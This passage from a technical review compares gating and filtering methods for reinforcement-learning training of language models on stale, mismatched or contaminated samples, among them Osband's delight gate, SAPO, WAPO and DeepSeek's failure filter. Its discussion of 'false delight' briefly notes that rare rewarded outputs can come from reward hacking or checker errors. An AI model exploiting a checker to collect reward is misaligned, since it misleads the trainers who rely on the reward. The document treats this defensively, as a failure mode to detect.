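A trainer can avoid importance weights by using each batch once, while the learner is still the policy that produced it. Pu and colleagues built CANOPY, a training method published in September 2026, on this principle. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AppWorld, a simulated environment in which an agent completes everyday tasks by writing code that operates apps. At each step the model attempted each of 90 tasks 32 times, and the trainer made a single update from all 2,880 attempts. The objective included PPO's clipping, but the clip never activated because the logged ratio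 was exactly 1 throughout.

After 90 steps, the model completed 79.5% of the tasks in the standard test set, up from 22.8% before training. A version that split each batch into two successive updates reached only 62.1%, even though the data for the second update came from a policy just one update old.

Pu and colleagues warn against blaming staleness for the whole 17.4-point gap. Splitting the batches also doubled the number of updates, made each one noisier and changed the behaviour of the optimiser. They ran each version only once. The measured KL divergence between the two policies was tiny, and clipping affected fewer than 0.3% of tokens at any step. Entropy did collapse in the split version, to 0.036 compared with 0.217 in the main run. Removing the KL penalty from the main recipe had almost the same effect on entropy, but reduced performance by only 7 points.

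The logged ratio of 1 probably doesn't rule out a mismatch between the software that generated the model's attempts and the software that trained it. Pu and colleagues used the training library verl, which, according to Jaghouar and colleagues, computes the ratio's denominator from the policy at the start of the optimisation step. If it did so here, the ratio compared the training software's probabilities with themselves and not with those of the generation software.

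Fresh data takes a lot of compute and time to generate. The main run took 259,200 attempts at only 90 different tasks, about 3.5 billion tokens, and 42 hours on 64 GPUs (roughly 2,690 GPU-hours). Each step took 28 minutes on average, and the trainer couldn't update until the slowest attempt had finished. Beam avoided this delay by accepting stale data.

Fresh sampling also doesn't correct for faults in the environment, such as server crashes that the checker would count as failures. Before computing the group's average reward, Pu and colleagues therefore dropped attempts with errors that the server reported as server faults. Before they stabilised the servers and added this rule, similar runs had levelled off at about 47% of tasks completed. Comparable recipes reached 73% to 74% afterwards. That difference is larger than the one between single and split updates.

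## Gating: scaling each update by what the sample can teach

Importance weights require the sampler's probabilities, and generating fresh data takes a lot of compute. A gate can do without both if it uses only quantities the trainer already has. The Delightful Policy Gradient, which Osband introduced in March 2026, gates each update using the sample's advantage and its surprisal under the current learner.

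### The delight gate

For an output a with advantage A, Osband multiplies the advantage by the surprisal and calls the product delight:

delight = A × (−log π(a))

gate = σ(delight / η)

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The temperature η controls how sharply the gate responds, and Osband sets it to 1 by default. The trainer multiplies the ordinary REINFORCE update by the gate. Each token in a sequence has its own gate.

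Because surprisal is a logarithm, the formula simplifies. For an advantage of size c, the gate is

1 / (1 + π(a)^(c/η)) for a success

π(a)^(c/η) / (1 + π(a)^(c/η)) for a failure

The table gives its values for advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 at a temperature of 1.

| Learner's probability of the output | Gate if it succeeds | Gate if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
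| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Outputs that the learner is already likely to produce get about half their normal weight whether they succeed or fail, which is much the same as halving the learning rate. Among rare outputs, successes keep nearly all their weight and failures lose nearly all of it. Osband reasons that a learner gains little from penalizing an output it already avoids, whereas a rare success is a discovery it would otherwise seldom repeat.

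A gate that depends only on the learner's probability can't keep rare successes while discarding rare failures. If a right answer and a wrong one each have a probability of 0.0001, the gate gives them the same weight. Osband states this as a proposition, and it applies to the reweighting by Yang and colleagues, which gives both answers about 70% of their weight. The sign of the advantage would separate them, but a gate based on the sign alone would treat a common mistake like a rare one. A gate that also uses surprisal still punishes common mistakes substantially.

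### What the gate does to contaminated updates

In the earlier tipping-point example, a learner gives the right answer 1% of the time, a wrong favourite 90%, a wrong runner-up 8% and a rare error 1%. A faulty source supplies a share ρ of the samples and always gives the rare error. With a baseline of 0.5, the log-probability of the right answer changes in proportion to

0.018 (1 − ρ) − 0.398 ρ without the gate

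0.022 (1 − ρ) − 0.036 ρ with it

Training therefore makes the right answer less likely when contamination exceeds 4% without the gate, or 38% with it. Most of the improvement comes from the gate scaling updates on the rare error by 0.09. The learner's own samples also help slightly more with the gate, because it weakens the harmful penalty on the runner-up more than the helpful penalty on the favourite.

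The protection depends on how much probability the learner assigns to the bad output. If the source always gave the runner-up, the threshold would rise only from 5% to 21%. In this example, a baseline of either zero or the average reward in the data would do better than the gate, because neither ever makes the right answer less likely.

The gate also helps when a source repeats one wrong answer to a question that the learner nearly always gets right. In the earlier example with 100 possible answers, ten identical failures in a batch of 100 reduced the cosine between the update and the true gradient to 0.76, and larger batches didn't help. With the gate, the cosine is about 0.98. The update becomes roughly twenty times shorter, because the failures had also supplied most of the movement along the true gradient, but this matters little if the optimiser rescales its steps. Osband's revised proposition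 states that, in the general case for a single question, the gate makes the sideways noise from contaminated failures vanish as the learner improves.

For the multiplication question, half the batch came from a generator that always answered 92. The gate reduces the angle between the average update and the true gradient from 46 to 32 degrees, without using any information about the generator.

Repeated updates on old data become safer too, because the gate limits how much the surrogate can gain from punishing a failure. For a failure with advantage −c, the contribution is

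−η log(1 + π(a)^(c/η))

and can't rise above zero. TOPR's weights have a similar effect, but they measure rarity relative to the sampler.

### Digits labelled by an old policy

In Osband's handwritten-digit experiment, the labels came from a copy of the network that was 1,000 updates old. Averaged over 30 runs, the delight gate reached an error of about 2% without using the sampler's probabilities, compared with 8% for exact importance weights and 90% for uncorrected REINFORCE.

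Osband also varied the delay from zero to 1,000 updates. Uncorrected REINFORCE deteriorated sharply once the delay exceeded three updates. With importance weights, the error rose gradually from 3% to 8%, while with the gate it stayed at or below 2%. At zero delay the importance weights are all 1, so the 3% is the error of an ordinary policy gradient on fresh data. The gate had a lower error even on fresh data, but most of its lead at the longest delay was due to stale data.

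Importance weights give the right average update but perform poorly. This is partly because unequal weights add noise, and partly because the weights shrink the updates from successes that the learner rarely produces. In Osband's test with a zero baseline, where only successes produce updates, importance weighting did worse than no correction.

### Reversing short sequences

The other main experiments use token reversal. A small transformer reads a sequence of symbols and has to write it backwards, and its reward is the share of symbols it gets right before its first mistake. In the standard version, each sequence has ten symbols, with two possible tokens for each. Osband trained each model for 1,000 updates on batches of 100 attempts and averaged the results over 30 runs.

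He compared the gate with importance weighting, PPO and PMPO, which treats above-average answers as examples to follow and below-average ones as examples to avoid. All four used the average reward for each prompt as the baseline. The experiments added five problems one at a time.

| Problem | How Osband created it | With the gate | With the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale actors | Each actor used one of the learner's last 31 versions | Error near zero | Error about ten times as high |
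| Probability mismatch | A fixed random shift in the sampler's scores | Error below 1% | Error above 30% |
| Faulty actors | 0.3% of outputs were all zeros | Low error | Error above 10% |
| Corrupted rewards | A coin toss replaced 1% of the rewards | Substantially lower error | Higher error |
| Injected successes | 0.1% of outputs were perfect solutions | Clear progress | Hardly any progress |

The last test used sequences of five symbols and a reward that penalised partial success. An answer that was 80% right scored −0.8, while a perfect one scored 1. A learner could therefore improve its score by getting the first symbol wrong, so a few perfect answers were injected as examples of how to score higher. PPO and PMPO needed about ten times as many of these as the gated method to make progress.

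Another experiment combined stale actors, faulty actors, corrupted rewards and injected successes, and still penalised partial success. Osband tuned each method on sequences of five symbols and then trained new models on longer ones. After 10,000 updates, the longest sequence solved averaged about 13 symbols with the gate, 8 with PMPO, 5 with PPO and 3.5 with importance weighting, over ten runs. A length counted as solved once the average training reward passed 0.5.

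The comparison with importance weighting is less fair here than in the digit experiment. When a fault or an injected solution replaced an actor's output, the stored probabilities still came from the ordinary actor, so the importance ratios were wrong for those samples. Real systems would have the same problem with an unknown fault, but the result doesn't show that the gate beats importance weighting with correct ratios.

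### How much of the lead comes from contamination

The other methods also did worse than the gate on clean data. In the token-reversal tests, the gate with actors up to 100 versions old did better than every alternative with actors at most one version old. The gate with 1% faulty outputs also beat every alternative with no faulty outputs. Osband notes that, with small probability mismatches, the other methods' errors were what they would have reached in 1,000 updates without any mismatch. The gate therefore did better in these tests partly because it learns faster.

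*Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) checks this directly. On token reversal with fresh samples and no added problems, the gate's error was again more than ten times lower than with the ordinary policy gradient, PPO or PMPO.

The extra speed comes from how the gate divides each update among the questions the network is trained on. With a baseline of zero, the ordinary policy gradient weights the gradient for each question's right answer by p, the learner's current probability of giving it. The gate changes the weight to p/(1 + p). A question that the learner gets right 99% of the time then has 5.5 times the weight of one it gets right 10% of the time, instead of 9.9 times. Supervised learning on labelled data would weight them equally. Osband found that on fresh digit data, the gate closed about half the gap between the ordinary policy gradient and supervised learning. Drawing more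 samples per image didn't let the ordinary gradient catch up, so the gain didn't come only from reducing noise.

The gate therefore changes the training objective. With a temperature of 1 and a zero baseline, training increases the sum of log(1 + p) over the questions instead of the sum of p. This gives more weight to hard questions, which is often useful, but it would happen even with clean data.

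On digits, plain REINFORCE with a zero baseline matched the gate, so avoiding all punishment was enough to deal with stale data. This also limits how much of the gate's benefit we can credit to surprisal. No published test compares the gate with TOPR or with a slightly lowered baseline, both of which were designed for outside data.

The models are also tiny. The transformer has about 100,000 parameters, and each of its standard runs takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor. Language models have tens of thousands of times as many parameters and choose among perhaps 100,000 tokens instead of two. Osband calls scale the central open question. He describes the experiments as controlled diagnostics and did not test a complete asynchronous training system. He has released the code, which makes the experiments easier to replicate, but no independent test of the delight gate on a large language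 model seems to have appeared, though a recent or obscure one could exist.

### Skipping the update altogether

*Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* makes the gate all-or-nothing. Training a network on a sample takes a forward pass, which computes its output probabilities, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient and needs about twice as much compute. Delight is available after the forward pass, so Osband's Kondo gate runs the backward pass only for samples with enough delight. The trainer can set a threshold λ and keep each sample with probability σ((delight − λ)/η), or keep a fixed share of every batch.

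On the digit task, keeping the top 3% of samples nearly matched the full gate and learned faster than the ordinary policy gradient, with about a hundredth of the backward passes. When Osband tuned the learning rate separately for each setting, keeping anywhere from 1% to 100% of samples eventually led to an error of about 0.5%. Keeping 100% is the ordinary policy gradient, so on this clean task the methods differed in speed but not in final error.

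On token reversal, training on 3% of the tokens solved sequences of up to 29 symbols, compared with 27 for the full gate. But that setting was too strict for large vocabularies, where keeping every token with positive delight was more reliable. Since surprisal is always positive, this rule drops every token with a negative advantage. It performed about as well as the full gate as the vocabulary grew, which again suggests that much of the benefit comes from leaving out negative updates.

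For a single question with rewards of 0 and 1, the zero-price version is equivalent to using a baseline of zero. Both train only on right answers, so their updates have no noise perpendicular to the correct direction. One right answer is enough to find that direction, and a learner that is right 1% of the time has a 95% chance of producing at least one in 300 samples. For the same learner, the ordinary policy gradient needs on the order of 10,000 samples if the baseline is well above zero and errors are spread evenly over many wrong answers.

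The compute savings remain theoretical because Osband counted backward passes and didn't measure running time. Ordinary software would still perform most of the computation for the skipped samples, and in a transformer the gradient for one token also passes through all the tokens before it. The Kondo gate was more sensitive to errors in the delight values than the full gate was.

### False delight

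A rare bad output that receives a good reward has the same advantage and surprisal as a real discovery, so it passes the gate at nearly full weight. Osband calls this false delight and considers it the method's main failure mode. It can result from luck, a mistake by the checker or a successful exploit.

Osband illustrates the role of luck with a choice between a certain $1 and a slot machine that pays $50 one time in a hundred. The slot machine is worth $0.50 on average. Suppose the learner nearly always takes the dollar, so that the baseline is about 1, and plays the slot machine 1% of the time. A win has an advantage of +49 and a loss has −1. Without the gate, the average push on the slot machine is

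0.01 × 49 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.50

and the learner plays it less. With the gate, wins keep their full weight but losses keep only 1% of theirs. The average becomes +0.48, and the learner plays the worse option more often. The exponential weights in advantage-weighted regression had the same weakness.

The theoretical limit depends on the ratio of σ, here the standard deviation of the rare action's reward, to Δ, the gap between the average rewards of the best action and the rare one. If the noise is normally distributed and the baseline is close to the best action's average reward, the rare action's reward exceeds the baseline in about 0.1% of draws when σ is a third of Δ, 16% when σ equals Δ, and 37% when σ is three times Δ. The gate opens wider for these lucky draws as the action becomes rarer. Osband points out that no rule using only one sample's reward and probability can distinguish a lucky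 draw from a real discovery.

Osband tested this by adding noise to the reward whenever the digit classifier answered 0. The gap in reward between right and wrong labels was 1. The gate did better than the ordinary policy gradient while the noise had a standard deviation below 1, but it collapsed at around 1, whereas the ordinary gradient got worse gradually. When he added equal noise to all the labels, both methods got worse together.

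#### False positives from the checker

Random grading errors shrink the ordinary average update without changing its direction. This is no longer true with a delight gate, because the gate treats a pass and a fail differently. With advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, the average push on a wrong answer becomes positive if the checker's false-positive rate exceeds

√π(a) / (1 + √π(a))

The limit is 9% for a wrong answer with a probability of 0.01 and 1% for one with a probability of 0.0001. Without the gate, it would be 50%.

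The language-model checker in the earlier table passed 33.6% of wrong answers. With that checker, the gate would, on average, make a wrong answer more likely if the learner gives it less than about a quarter of the time. A right answer with a probability of 0.01 would get about three times the push of an equally rare wrong one. But if 90% of the data were bad, the wrong answers would get about three times as much push in total as the right ones. The gate would then bring back the drift towards a bad majority that negative updates were supposed to prevent.

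The token-reversal test with corrupted rewards is consistent with this, since the error stayed low only when coin tosses replaced no more than about 1% of the rewards.

#### The recommended limits

For larger systems, Osband recommends normalising advantages within each group of answers to the same prompt, because otherwise doubling every reward doubles every delight and makes the gate sharper. Osband also recommends clipping extreme advantages, capping surprisal at about 20 and adding clipped importance ratios where the sampler's probabilities are reliable. Trainers should also inspect the samples with the most delight for checker errors and reward hacking.

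Clipping advantages would help with the slot machine. A limit of 1 reduces the average gated push from +0.48 to almost zero, though it should be negative. The cap on surprisal would do very little against false delight, because at a surprisal of 20, which corresponds to a probability of two in a billion, an advantage of 0.5 already gives a gate of 0.99995. Inspecting high-delight samples is probably the most useful precaution, since it adds information that the gate doesn't have.

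### Escaping a wrong favourite

A "corner" is a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one answer. If that answer is suboptimal, the ordinary policy gradient can be very slow to leave the corner, even with exact gradients and no contamination. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies how the gate changes this.

Suppose three answers earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the learner gives them 2%, 94% and 4% of the time. The worst answer pulls the average reward down to 0.87, so the second-best answer has a small positive advantage. Each answer's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage, so the second-best answer's score rises about eleven times as fast as the best answer's, and the learner gives the second-best answer even more often.

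A gate that drops all negative advantages removes the worst answer's influence. In this example, the best answer's score then rises and the favourite's falls. At a temperature of 1, the gate only reduces the imbalance, and the favourite's score still rises about 15% faster than the best answer's. The theorem for nonzero temperatures guarantees that the best answer will gain on the favourite, but only if the learner is close enough to the corner and the best answer has a reasonable share of the remaining probability.

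Mei and Osband prove that, for the version that drops all negative advantages, the time to leave the region near the corner or catch up with the favourite grows at most logarithmically with the initial ratio of the favourite's probability to the best answer's. The ordinary gradient can take exponentially long. They also prove that the gate eventually reaches the best policy at any fixed temperature, and that the remaining shortfall after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The ordinary gradient has the same long-run rate, so the improvement comes early in training.

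An experiment with digit images supports the theory. Mei and Osband first trained the network to give the same wrong digit for every image, for 1 to 10,000 steps, and then switched to reinforcement learning. Longer bad training led to worse final results with the ordinary gradient but hardly changed the final error with the gate. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

The proofs assume a separate set of scores for each situation. Mei and Osband give a counterexample for shared parameters. A learner faces one of two situations with equal probability, and a single parameter sets its probability p of taking a risky action in both. The action has a reward of 10 in one situation and −100 in the other, while doing nothing has a reward of 0. Because p is the same in both situations, the best available policy is never to take the risk, and training with the ordinary gradient reaches it. With the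 gate at a temperature of 1, training instead settles at a p of about 0.116, where the expected reward is −5.2.

The gate fails here because it suppresses rare, bad samples, and the loss of 100 is one of them. The network in the digit experiment also shared parameters and the gate still helped, so the counterexample doesn't rule the method out. But it is a reason for caution where a rare failure is much worse than an ordinary one. Neither the theorems nor the counterexample involve outside data.

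### Gates based on the importance ratio

Several other methods gate updates by how far the learner has moved from the sampler. PPO's clipping is a crude gate, since it either keeps an update or removes it. Smooth versions gradually reduce the update's weight as the learner moves further away.

Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Importance Sampling*, propose rejection-gated policy optimization. They replace the importance ratio r in the objective with σ(k(r − 1)), where k is usually 5. Differentiating this gives each update the weight

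k σ(k(r − 1)) (1 − σ(k(r − 1))) r

which is large near a ratio of 1 and small far from it. The bounded weight gives the update finite variance even when a few ratios are enormous, at the price of some bias.

This gate doesn't depend on the sign of the advantage, so it can't preserve rare successes. If the sampler gives a right answer 10% of the time and the learner gives it 1% of the time, the ratio is 0.1, and the update keeps less than 0.5% of the weight it would have at a ratio of 1, whereas an exact importance weight would keep 10%.

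Sun and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, with three runs each. The table gives average returns and standard deviations after a million steps.

| Robot | PPO | Rejection gate |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,107 ± 1,489 | 3,006 ± 790 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,653 ± 853 | 2,998 ± 412 |
| One-legged hopper | 1,732 ± 661 | 1,727 ± 238 |
| Four-legged Ant | 709 ± 237 | 1,043 ± 178 |

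The rejection gate was clearly better on the walker and varied less between runs on all four tasks. But the method also includes an adaptive KL penalty, which Sun and colleagues credit with keeping extreme ratios from arising, so the results don't isolate the gate's effect. Three runs are also few for such noisy tasks. Elsewhere in the same paper, PPO averaged 2,247 on HalfCheetah after the same number of steps.

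They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to give helpful answers, using scores from a reward model. Their method's average reward was 0.243, compared with 0.236 for GRPO and 0.211 for PPO, but these differences are within the variation between runs. The methods differed more clearly in KL divergence from the starting model, which was 0.36 for theirs, 0.78 for GRPO and 0.43 for PPO. Their method had a separate KL penalty towards the starting model and GRPO had none, which probably explains much of the gap between those two.

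#### A steeper gate for failures

Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, use a similar gate on each token but take the sign of the advantage into account. Their method, SAPO, comes from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models. It multiplies a token's importance-weighted update by

4 q (1 − q), with q = σ(τ(r − 1))

The factor is 1 at a ratio of 1 and falls smoothly on both sides. A larger temperature τ makes the gate steeper, the opposite of Osband's η. SAPO uses a larger τ for tokens with negative advantages, so their updates shrink faster as the ratio moves away from 1.

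Gao and colleagues argue that negative updates are less stable because they raise the scores of a huge number of irrelevant tokens. This needs qualification, since most of the increase goes to tokens that already had high probability. The squeezing effect seems a better reason for caution about negative updates.

SAPO also responded to GSPO, an earlier Qwen method that clips whole answers according to their average token ratio. A few extreme tokens can push an answer outside GSPO's range, and GSPO then discards the updates from all the other tokens too. SAPO reduces only the extreme tokens' updates. Measurements on more than a billion tokens showed that most ratios were close to 1, with a wider spread in a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token.

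According to Gao and colleagues, SAPO trained more stably than GRPO and GSPO on maths problems and reached higher first-try accuracy with a similar training budget. The steeper gate for failures made early collapse much less likely. The Qwen team used SAPO to train its Qwen3-VL models for text and images, so it has worked in a large production system, unlike the delight gate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods, including SAPO, may eventually become unstable.

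The shape of the gate seems to matter little. *Smooth Gate Functions for Soft Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) tried several alternatives to the sigmoid and found that they all behaved similarly. Temperatures of 10 for successes and 12 for failures worked best. With SAPO's gate, those temperatures would reduce the update at a ratio of 0.8 or 1.2 to 42% for a success and 31% for a failure, before multiplying by the ratio.

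SAPO still suppresses rare successes whose ratios are far from 1. It also weakens the penalty on bad tokens that the learner has become more likely to produce, and Karaman and colleagues saw training collapse when they capped that penalty. The delight gate, by contrast, keeps about half the weight for any failure to which the learner assigns high probability.

### Stopping when a reused batch becomes harmful

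A gate can also act on a whole update instead of single samples. Generating answers can take more than 80% of the computing time in this kind of training, so Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Reusing*, wanted to make several updates from each batch. Reusing batches sped up learning at first but then led to a severe drop in performance.

They looked inside the network for an early sign of the drop. In six language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the drop coincided with a surge in how fast the output layer's weights changed. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The rest of the network remained stable, and the surge didn't occur when they used each batch only once.

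This pattern arises partly because the error signal reaches the output layer directly but weakens as it passes through other layers to reach the earlier ones. Miao and colleagues prove that, for a token with probability π, the squared length of the gradient in an earlier layer is at most C/(1 − π)² times that in the output layer. Their estimates of C were typically below 0.1. The difference between layers is therefore greatest for improbable tokens, including those whose importance ratios have become very large during reuse.

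They also link the output layer's gradient G to the distance between the learner and the policy that generated the batch:

average of r² − 1 ≥ ‖G‖² / c − 1

Here r is a token's importance ratio, and c depends mainly on the largest advantages and internal states in the batch. If c stays roughly constant, a large enough gradient means the learner has moved far from the sampler. But the gradient can also be small when the learner has moved far, because updates from different tokens can cancel.

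The method, dynamic gradient gating, compares the size of this gradient with its recent values. If it detects an unusual surge, it discards the update and moves on to a new batch before the gradient reaches the optimiser, whose running averages would otherwise carry the damage into later updates.

Miao and colleagues tested the method on maths, web shopping, simulated household tasks and question answering with a search tool. It matched or exceeded training that used each batch once. In the best cases, it was 2.93 times as sample-efficient and 2.14 times as fast.

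This kind of gate addresses staleness that builds up during reuse. It would probably miss a source that was faulty from the start of training, because the normal gradient size would already reflect the faulty samples. It also discards the good samples in a batch along with the bad ones.

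## Filtering: removing samples before the update

A filter drops doubtful samples altogether, whereas a gate usually still gives them some weight. Filtering is easy to add to an existing algorithm, but a hard cut-off was much less reliable than weighting in Hong and colleagues' robot experiments.

Filtering also changes the sampling distribution. Even if the learner generated every answer itself, the answers that pass a test no longer appear at the rates at which the learner generates them. A filter can therefore introduce the same kind of bias it is meant to remove.

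### Keeping only correct answers

The simplest filter selects samples by their reward. In RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), the model answers each prompt several times, and the trainer keeps the answers with the highest reward, usually the correct ones. The model then trains to imitate them, as in reward-weighted regression, and the process repeats with fresh samples.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared RAFT with more complex algorithms on maths problems, using four answers per prompt. It also tested RAFT++, which adds importance ratios and PPO's clipping because the trainer makes several updates from each batch. The table shows average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

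| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO while training only on successful samples. Clipping was essential, since a version with importance ratios but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

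RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. By then RAFT++'s entropy had fallen much further than GRPO's, so Xiong and colleagues think it had stopped exploring different solutions. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 kept the Llama model's answers more varied and improved its later results. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety when they trained only on correct answers.

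### Dropping prompts with no correct answer

A trainer can also filter whole prompts. If every sampled answer to a prompt is wrong, REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline pushes down the probability of all of them. In GRPO, such a prompt adds nothing to the policy gradient, because all its answers have zero advantage.

Xiong and colleagues tested how much this matters by trying several changes to REINFORCE on the Llama model. Dropping prompts whose answers were all wrong gave the largest gain in training reward, while dropping prompts whose answers were all right helped little. Dropping both kinds kept entropy steadier and raised the reward slightly. Also dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They conclude that most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes from ignoring the all-wrong prompts.

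A short calculation suggests why this filter can help even on fresh data. Suppose the learner answers a question correctly with probability p and the trainer samples n answers. REINFORCE with these rewards has an average update of 2∇p, and the all-wrong groups contribute (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ∇p of it. If p is 1% and n is 4, 96% of the groups are all wrong, but they contribute only 49% of the average update. Dropping them removes most of the noisy updates and roughly halves the average update on that question without changing its direction. Training then gives less weight to hard questions relative to easier ones.

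One ablation doesn't fit this account. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward also gives every all-wrong prompt an advantage of zero, yet this change alone increased the KL divergence from the starting model and didn't improve the reward. Ignoring all-wrong prompts may explain much of GRPO's success, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring them.

Reinforce-Rej, which drops both kinds of prompt, averaged 56.4% with Qwen and 28.5% with Llama, practically the same as GRPO. It also stayed closer to the starting model. But it still penalizes wrong answers to the prompts it keeps, so it offers little protection if a faulty source supplies some of the answers in a mixed group.

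### Keeping only above-average answers

Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO) keeps GRPO's baseline, importance ratios and upper clipping limit, but removes every answer whose advantage isn't positive. A prompt contributes nothing to the update if none of its answers scores above the average. The method comes from *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*.

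Suppose a question has rewards of 0 and 1, the samples are fresh, and the learner succeeds with probability q. Answers above the baseline then contribute (1 − q)∇q to the average update, and answers below it contribute q∇q. WAPO keeps only the first part, which is 90% of the update for a question the learner gets right 10% of the time but only 10% for one it gets right 90% of the time. RAFT has no 1 − q factor, so it doesn't scale down the update in this way on questions the learner has nearly mastered.

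The researchers chose this filter after training a three-billion-parameter SmolLM3 model on different subsets of tokens. They called a sampled token a peak if its probability was at least Σπ², the chance that two samples from the model are the same token, and a valley otherwise.

| Tokens used for training | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewarded peaks | Stable, but stopped improving early |
| Rewarded valleys | Entropy rose and the text became random |
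| Punished peaks | Entropy rose and the text became random |
| Punished valleys | Often improved at first, then became repetitive |

Training on all the rewarded tokens, both peaks and valleys, did about as well as DAPO with every token. When trained on all the punished tokens, the model learned quickly but later collapsed.

WAPO gained most on tasks where the other methods collapsed or stopped improving early. Two of these, OTT-QA and HotpotQA, require the model to search for several facts and combine them to answer a question. WAPO beat the best stable alternative on OTT-QA by 9.9% with Qwen3-4B and 3.2% with Gemma3-4B, and on HotpotQA by 4.5% and 10.6% respectively. On maths it roughly matched the alternatives. On AIME 2025, the Qwen model solved 45.1% of the problems after maths training with GRPO but only 36.4% or 38.4% after maths training with WAPO, depending on which of the paper's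 tables is correct.

The comparison may make negative updates look more dangerous than they are. After tuning, the GRPO baseline used a clipping range so wide that it never removed a negative update. However, training also collapsed with tighter clipping.

WAPO also beat RAFT++ on a set of maths problems. RAFT++ divides each answer's update by the answer's length, which gives tokens in short answers more weight. The model trained with RAFT++ ended up giving very terse answers. WAPO divides by the same fixed length for every answer. Results can therefore depend on how a trainer averages the samples that remain after filtering, as well as on which samples it removes.

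### Keeping samples whose rewards are reliable

A trainer can keep the answers whose rewards are most reliable instead of those whose rewards are highest. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* that a reward model for code was more reliable when it gave high or low scores than moderate ones. Their method, PF-PPO, samples N answers to each prompt, ranks them with the reward model and passes only some of them to PPO.

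They measured how well rewards predict actual scores under several selection rules, using tasks where each answer's actual score was known. They grouped answers with similar rewards, then fitted a straight line that predicts each group's actual score from its reward. The coefficient of determination, R², is the share of the variation in actual scores that the line explains. The table shows R² for a model before reinforcement learning. The rules ranked in the same order at checkpoints from the middle and end of training.

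| Rule | Answers used for training | R² |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | All answers equally | 0.886 |
| Best of N | Only the highest-ranked answer | 0.454 |
| Best-random | Half highest-ranked, half random others | 0.922 |
| Best-worst | Half highest-ranked, half lowest-ranked | 0.952 |

The best-worst and best-random rules therefore looked most promising. Zhang and colleagues report that PF-PPO improved results by 7.9% on HumanEval and 0.7% on MBPP, two sets of Python problems, and by 10.0% on a harder set from LeetCode contests. These were the best results for seven-billion-parameter models at the time. PF-PPO also helped on Chinese primary-school maths problems with different reward models.

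R² can be higher on the selected answers even if the reward model's errors are no smaller, because R² also depends on how spread out the actual scores are. Suppose the rewards explain a variance of 0.8 in the actual scores and leave 0.1 unexplained, so R² is 0.89. If the errors stay the same, choosing the extremes might double the explained variance to 1.6 and raise R² to 0.94, while keeping only the best answers might cut the explained variance to 0.08 and lower R² to 0.44. These values are close to those in the table, so differences in spread could account for much of the pattern. The extra spread is still useful because it makes real differences between answers larger relative to the errors.

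The best-worst rule also over-represents bad answers by design. If N is 8, the lowest-ranked answer is an eighth of what the policy produced but half of the training data. PPO then treats the selected answers as if the policy had produced them at this rate. The rule also relies on extreme scores being trustworthy. Kwa and colleagues showed that the highest scores are the least informative when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so a trainer would need to check R² for each new reward model. That check requires some true scores, which are easy to obtain for code and much harder for open-ended writing.

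### Removing failures far from the learner

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a filter that tests how far an answer is from what the learner would write. It removes an answer o if both of these conditions hold:

A < 0

(1/|o|) Σₜ log(μ(oₜ)/π(oₜ)) > δ

Here |o| is the number of tokens in the answer, μ(oₜ) and π(oₜ) are the probabilities of its t-th token under the sampler and the learner, and δ is a threshold the trainer sets. The left side of the second condition is the answer's average loss in log-probability per token since sampling. Because μ comes directly from the inference engine, this average reflects both staleness and software mismatch.

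*DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that models learn most from their own mistakes, and that failures far from the current policy can mislead or destabilise training. This agrees with Le Roux and colleagues' analysis of negative updates. The paper's only evidence for the rule is the observation that it improved stability in some settings where training would otherwise have been unstable. No ablation shows how large the effect is or how sensitive it is to δ.

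In the multiplication example, the broken generator raised the frequency of 92 from 0.10 to 0.55, so the log ratio for 92 is log(0.55/0.10), or 1.7. For 112, the learner's usual mistake, it is −0.7. Any threshold between 0 and 1.7 would remove every 92 and keep every 112. The average updates to the scores of 102, 112 and 92 would become +0.10, −0.10 and almost zero, and the angle from the true gradient would fall from 46 to 12 degrees. The rule works only if the logged probabilities are right. If a fault replaced the output but the system still logged the ordinary sampler's probabilities, the rule would not detect the failures.

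Because the filter averages log ratios over the whole answer, it removes all of a divergent failure, including the ordinary-looking tokens after the first unlikely one. Those later tokens may do more harm than the unlikely token itself. But a few extreme tokens hardly change the average of a long answer, so the filter may keep an answer that contains them. Ten tokens with log ratios of 5 raise the average of a 10,000-token answer by only 0.005.

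The DeepSeek team's sampler also excludes the least likely tokens at each position when it generates answers, so those tokens never become training targets. This makes the sampler differ from the learner, which the team found destabilised training. The trainer therefore stores the permitted tokens for each position and applies the same restriction when it computes the learner's probabilities.

### Removing statistical outliers

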